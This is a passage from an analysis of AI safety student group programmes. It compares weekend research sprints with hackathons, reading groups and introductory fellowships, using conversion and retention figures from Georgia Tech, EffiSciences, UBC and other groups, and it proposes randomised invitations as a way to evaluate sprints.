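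Open sprints need a different evaluation design because they turn away almost nobody. Apart Research describes its sprints as open to anyone, and the question about experience on the sign-up form for its December 2026 event is optional. Researchers could use judges' scores to compare teams that narrowly won a place in the Fellowship with teams that narrowly missed one, but this would measure the effect of the Fellowship rather than the sprint.

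A student group could instead randomise its invitations. It would personally invite a randomly chosen half of its mailing list to the sprint, while leaving the event open to everyone. A term later, it would count the engaged members in each half, including people who ignored the invitation. If it counted only those who came, it would again be comparing keen people with less keen ones.

Suppose a group invites 100 of the 200 people on a list to a sprint. Of those invited, 20 come and 12 are engaged members a term later. Of the other 100, 5 come and 9 are engaged members a term later. The invitations produced 15 extra participants and 3 extra members, so about one in five of the people who came because of the invitation became engaged members because of the sprint. This assumes that the invitation affects membership only by getting people to the sprint, not by, say, reminding them that the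 group exists.

A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take more than 3,000 people, so many groups would have to run the same draw and pool their results. A hub with more applicants than seats, like the one in Bogotá, could also fill its last places by lottery. But people who lost the draw could still join the sprint online, so the comparison would show only the added effect of attending in person.

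## Sprints compared with reading groups and introductory fellowships

Yixiong and Parv report that in 2024–25 about half of the people who submitted to the Georgia Tech student group's hackathon track went on to join its introductory fellowship or become engaged members. They estimate that fewer than 20 per cent of fellows became engaged members. At first sight, the hackathon's rate is at least two and a half times as high.

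But the hackathon figure counts joining the fellowship as a success, while the fellowship figure counts only people who stayed involved afterwards. Yixiong's *College technical AI safety hackathon retrospective* reports about 50 submitters, so about 25 people took one of the two next steps. If all 25 joined the fellowship and stayed involved at the same rate as other fellows, fewer than five became engaged members, or under 10 per cent of submitters. If all 25 became engaged members, the rate was 50 per cent. The true rate could be anywhere between the two.

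Yixiong and Parv also estimate that over 90 per cent of the group's organisers and engaged members are past fellows. Few people can therefore have gone from the hackathon to engaged membership without taking the fellowship. That doesn't prove the fellowship is better at winning people over. The group invited fellows to apply for its research programmes after six weeks and recruited new organisers from among them, so anyone who wanted to get involved had a good reason to take the fellowship.

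The two rates also have different denominators. The fellowship rate includes everyone who was admitted and then quit, while the hackathon rate leaves out people who looked at the track and did nothing. About 100 people had some contact with the track's safety material, and the 25 counted as successes are a quarter of them. Technical fellowship cohorts shrank by about half the following year. If that also happened in 2024–25, and no one who quit became engaged, the fellowship rate among people who finished was just under 40 per cent. The hackathon rate is therefore higher both among people who started (25 per cent against just under 20) and among people who finished (50 per cent against just under 40), though the hackathon defines success more loosely.

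Submitters had also chosen a safety track at an event with many other tracks, so some would probably have applied for the fellowship anyway. The group had promised automatic places to the top two teams, but at three people per team that covers only about six of the 25. The figures do not show that sprints convert people better than fellowships do.

### Who stays to the end

In its 2025–26 report, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative calls its introductory fellowships its most impactful offering and the way it finds dedicated members. The group listed no hackathon that year, so this ranking does not compare fellowships with hackathons. It accepted roughly 43 people into policy cohorts and 126 into technical cohorts. Policy cohorts ended at about 85 per cent of their starting size and technical cohorts at about 50 per cent, so about 100 of the 169 people finished.

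Other large courses have lost people at a similar rate. In late 2022, the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment enrolled about 130 people in a joint introductory course, and about 60 (46 per cent) were still attending when the two groups reported on it. The Bogotá hub accepted about 60 people for its sprint, and 25 of them (42 per cent) submitted a report. The share who finish can be similar, even though a sprint loses most of its people before Friday evening and a course loses them week by week.

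A sprint does not necessarily take less time than a reading group or fellowship. Georgia Tech's 2024–25 fellowship met for six 90-minute sessions, which is nine hours plus reading. UBC's course took about 14 hours, with all the reading done during sessions. Participants in Apart's 2022 events worked for an average of 16 or 17 hours. A weekend sprint is easier to fit into a term, but it leaves no time between sessions to read further or reconsider.

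Reading groups are smaller than sprints or introductory fellowships. UBC's drop-in policy group averaged about five people, and Lucy and Josh recommend that anyone who can run a programme requiring more commitment do that instead. Georgia Tech's group for graduate students averaged about eight people, five of them regulars, and led to one research project. At MIT, a reading group on the science of deep learning had about eight active participants. It generated research ideas and kept experienced members interested, but was less effective at outreach, its original purpose.

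Small reading groups can still grow. The Harvard and MIT groups began as about 15 students who met weekly to read papers. *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026), an appeal for new founders, now counts them among the field's strongest sources of talent. The reading format was not the only cause, since their growth in 2022 took more than a dozen organisers, each working over ten hours a week.

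### Results by activity in France

EffiSciences, a French non-profit that works with universities, ran hackathons, courses and bootcamps in the same year. Dana, Ségerie and Berthet reported the results of each in 2023.

| Activity | People reached | Later involvement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ten-day bootcamps (ML4Good) | 36 | 16 highly involved | 44% |
| Turing Seminar, taught at three universities | 40 | 5 looking to build their skills | 13% |
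| Two hackathons of its own | 150 | 3 highly involved | 2% |
| Talks for students | 250 | about 10 still in contact | 4% |

EffiSciences also hosted four Apart sprints, but mostly for people who were already involved, so they have no comparable conversion rate.

The hackathons cost about €12,000, or €4,000 for each person who became highly involved. The bootcamps cost about €900 a participant, or roughly €2,000 for each person who became highly involved. These figures exclude staff time. Dana and colleagues thought they had spent too much time and money on the hackathons, although the events made EffiSciences better known in France.

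But these figures are a poor guide to a 48-hour sprint. One of the two hackathons ran remotely for two months and was part of an assignment for an AI course. Both were among EffiSciences' first big events. The bootcamps took people who were already motivated, so some of the interest attributed to them may have come from an earlier talk or hackathon. Being "highly involved" is also a stricter criterion than looking to build one's skills. Even so, the same organisers recruited more people from a class of 40 than from hackathons with 150 participants, and they still considered the class an inefficient way to engage people.

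### A poll of organisers

*AI Safety University Organizing* reports how about 15 organisers voted on a list of claims in August 2024 at OASIS 3.0, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups. They agreed, by 5 votes to 2, that groups should start newcomers on something shorter than a fellowship, to avoid wasting effort on people who won't engage further. But they rejected, by 7 to 2.5, the claim that even introductory fellowships should have hands-on content, such as writing code.

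A sprint is short and hands-on, so some of the votes favour it and others count against it. The shorter opening could instead be a course of three to five weeks, which the guide also mentions. Some people who voted against hands-on content may have wanted to keep it for later. The organisers preferred, by 6 to 2, to run machine learning bootcamps as a few long, intense sessions instead of short weekly ones, and they thought, by 7 to 5, that research projects were generally a good activity after the introductory course.

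Fewer than half of those present voted for or against the shorter opening. If organisers in general were evenly divided, seven of them would still split at least 5 to 2 in its favour nearly a quarter of the time. Seven people also wanted to discuss the claim further. The guide, written after the discussion, says that an introductory programme should ideally last about seven weeks and that hands-on content is beneficial, but marks both points as uncertain. The poll records what a few experienced people thought more than two years ago, and none of the claims compared the results of the two formats.

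### Builders, credentials and ability

The argument for hands-on programmes is that they appeal to ambitious students. An organiser who had done the marketing for a student group at Columbia recalled that a poster inviting people to talk about AI drew applicants, but not the talented machine learning students the group wanted. The organiser's preferred example was Machine Learning at Berkeley, a student club with about 50 members who work 15 hours a week without pay. The club admits about 7 per cent of applicants, and its projects often become published papers. On this view, an AI safety group should offer skills and credentials, let many people try research, and invest in those who do well.

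Much of this supports long, selective project programmes more than sprints. A weekend sprint is open to anyone and rarely produces a paper, since at most 8 per cent of projects reach the Apart Fellowship. EffiSciences' teams won three prizes at the Apart sprints it hosted, but nobody had finished and published any of the proposals when Dana and colleagues wrote their report. Participants normally leave a sprint with a short report to show employers.

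Projects may also attract people who care about AI but not about its dangers. An Oxford organiser said their group put research projects after a reading course partly to avoid training people who would go on to make AI more powerful. A Harvard and MIT organiser had found that many participants in the groups' research programme seemed indifferent to safety. Their introductory course spent several weeks on safety before the technical material, which gave uninterested people time to leave.

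A new group at the University of Southern California (USC) showed both effects. It combined readings with coding assignments and attracted 30 students with strong machine learning backgrounds. One of its organisers thought the students had liked the coding more than the readings, but many members still weren't convinced that advanced AI could threaten humanity's survival. The organiser planned to add more discussion of the risks. The Mexican participants who arrived expecting to build a product are a milder case, since mentors could redirect them on the first day.

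Students can commit to a weekend more easily than to a course, which matters most to groups with too few applicants, but some groups have too many. In autumn 2025, Georgia Tech's fellowships drew 244 applications for about 80 places, and the group thinks it missed several great people because it lacked room. UBC's group accepted 32 of its first 58 applicants. A sprint could still reach students who would never apply for a course, but groups like these would probably gain more from extra facilitators.

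Sprints also let organisers watch people work, and Apart Research uses them for this. Georgia Tech's group has found watching people work useful for choosing organisers too. It gives candidates a two-week trial to see how quickly they respond, whether they work well with the team and how many hours they put in, which it says it can hardly learn from applications or interviews. A two-day sprint can show whether someone can get an experiment working in a weekend, but not whether they will still be reliable in a month. Many of the people Georgia Tech's organisers mentored on longer projects said yes at the start and slacked off later.

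### Contact and time

Organisers who favour courses argue that people seldom change their career plans after a single event. Georgia Tech's group says that changing them takes frequent contact and more than blogs and talks. Its leaders hold about four one-to-one conversations a week with newcomers. Two of its three success stories began over a meal. In one, Yixiong had dinner with Parv on a Tuesday and made him an organiser within about a week. Parv is now chief of staff at METR.

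These stories suggest that regular contact helps, and a course is only one way to provide it. A host can also meet participants after a sprint, as Gelves did in Bogotá. But a course has a timetable, which gives everybody a reason to come back the next week. This is a considerable advantage for volunteer organisers with little time, because they don't have to arrange each meeting separately.

Weekly meetings alone are not enough, though. Georgia Tech's group ran technical study groups where about 40 people worked through a demanding curriculum and could ask for mentoring. Only two still work with the group. The group concluded that such a curriculum needs more contact and replaced the study groups with workshops of two to three hours. UBC used the same curriculum with 15 people, who met for four hours every Thursday. Dinner was provided, and a doctoral student answered questions. Few people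 dropped out, and a couple kept meeting in the summer. The doctoral student attributed this mostly to luck, and thought the food had probably mattered most.

People also need time to think the reasons through. Josh suspects this often takes months or years, which would count against a seven-week course as well as a weekend. *Help us launch AI safety university groups* reports that it is not uncommon for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. Both may be right, since Josh's estimate is about ordinary students and the report's is about the fastest. EffiSciences' ten-day bootcamps are also evidence that a short programme can work if it is intense enough. They had about seven hours of technical sessions a day at first, with talks in the evenings. Dana and colleagues think much of the value came from showing people that they could be doing meaningful work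 within two years.

Many participants in the Harvard and MIT course liked the sessions on interpretability best, but these came in weeks seven and eight, after many people had left, so the organisers decided to move technical material earlier. Georgia Tech's group, by contrast, is now adding material on strategy and the case for AI safety and reducing the number of technical papers. An early sprint would give technically minded students something to do before they lost interest, but it would leave them little time to consider why the work matters. After running hackathons, EffiSciences concluded that participants should have spent the time discussing the risks instead of programming.

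### The value of a first research experience

An organiser at the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, argued that giving very junior students their first research experience is among the most valuable things a group can do. Competitive mentoring programmes seldom accept these students. At Chicago, experienced organisers manage the projects, and outside mentors need to give only a little time. The organiser thought this could bring students about a year closer to qualifying for a job at an AI safety organisation, though qualifying would still take at least three years in total. The work is therefore most valuable if transformative AI is more than five years away, which the organiser expected, while admitting that this expectation might have biased the argument.

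Two people from Georgia Tech partly disagreed. One wanted to reserve research places for the best people, because a first project is often most fruitful in a highly competent team. The other said that more than 95 per cent of the new undergraduates who volunteered for research with the group already had some exposure to technical research, and that the valuable step for them was a first published work on AI safety.

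The two campuses may attract different students. People with research experience in another field may also still know nothing about AI safety. Of the 13 people in Bogotá who answered a survey beforehand, two had published work in AI safety, and nobody in Mexico had. A sprint can give such people a first project in the field, whatever their experience elsewhere. It does much less for someone who already has research experience and needs a publication.

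The Harvard and MIT organiser advised the USC group against starting a research programme without experienced mentors, because frustrated beginners might turn away from AI safety altogether. This risk is probably smaller in a sprint than in a term-long project, because a weekend limits how long anyone can be stuck and Apart supplies online mentors. A host whose participants are mostly beginners should still have someone in the room who can help.

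### Combining a sprint with a course

A group can recruit for its course by running a sprint just before the course begins. Georgia Tech did this in effect, and about half of the submitters took a further step. The Chilean group had less success. Its course was delayed after its first sprint, and it received only three fellowship applications after its later contest. Groups should therefore open applications by Sunday evening and expect most participants not to apply.

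A sprint can instead come at the end of a course. In November 2023, EffiSciences held a two-day hackathon after the Turing Seminar at two leading French universities, and 44 participants, many working alone, submitted 28 projects. One student tested a method for finding interpretable features inside an image-recognition network. Of 100 features chosen at random, 46 had a single clear meaning, compared with 2 of 100 individual neurons. Most of the other projects summarised or criticised existing work, on subjects such as open-source models and DeepMind's plans for alignment, and one was a short story about a deceptive AI. A good literature review is useful practice for a student, but organisers who want experiments need to ask for them and supply the code.

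People who finish a course already know why the subject matters, so they can spend the weekend on the research. Dana and colleagues found the Apart sprints excellent for students at this stage. The sprints were also cheap for EffiSciences, which only had to book a room while Apart paid for the food. But a sprint at the end of a course can't bring back people who have already left, and about half did in Georgia Tech's technical cohorts.

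Requiring a project may help participants who stay in the course to finish it. BAISH, the AI safety group in Buenos Aires, runs a 13-week course with sessions for a mentored mini-project. Participants must attend seven of nine sessions and complete the project to receive a certificate. Optional projects produced little at UBC and Georgia Tech. A requirement could also make more people quit, so groups that try it should record how many people start as well as how many finish.

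Yixiong and Parv would prefer to use sprints to bring together doctoral students in machine learning. They estimate that a good first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only need to redirect their research. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* (2025) similarly argues for focusing on graduate students and holding small gatherings instead of large events. A commenter objected that people with little experience in AI safety have often done some of the best work, and that undergraduates may be the better choice over two years.

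Graduate students are also hard to attract. The organisers polled in 2024 were very confident of this, and some suggested offering them a role as a mentor or leader. A sprint can offer such roles because each team of beginners could use someone who has run experiments before. A university group with a graduate reading group could look for mentors there first. Georgia Tech's reading group has about eight people at a typical meeting, which would be enough for two or three teams.
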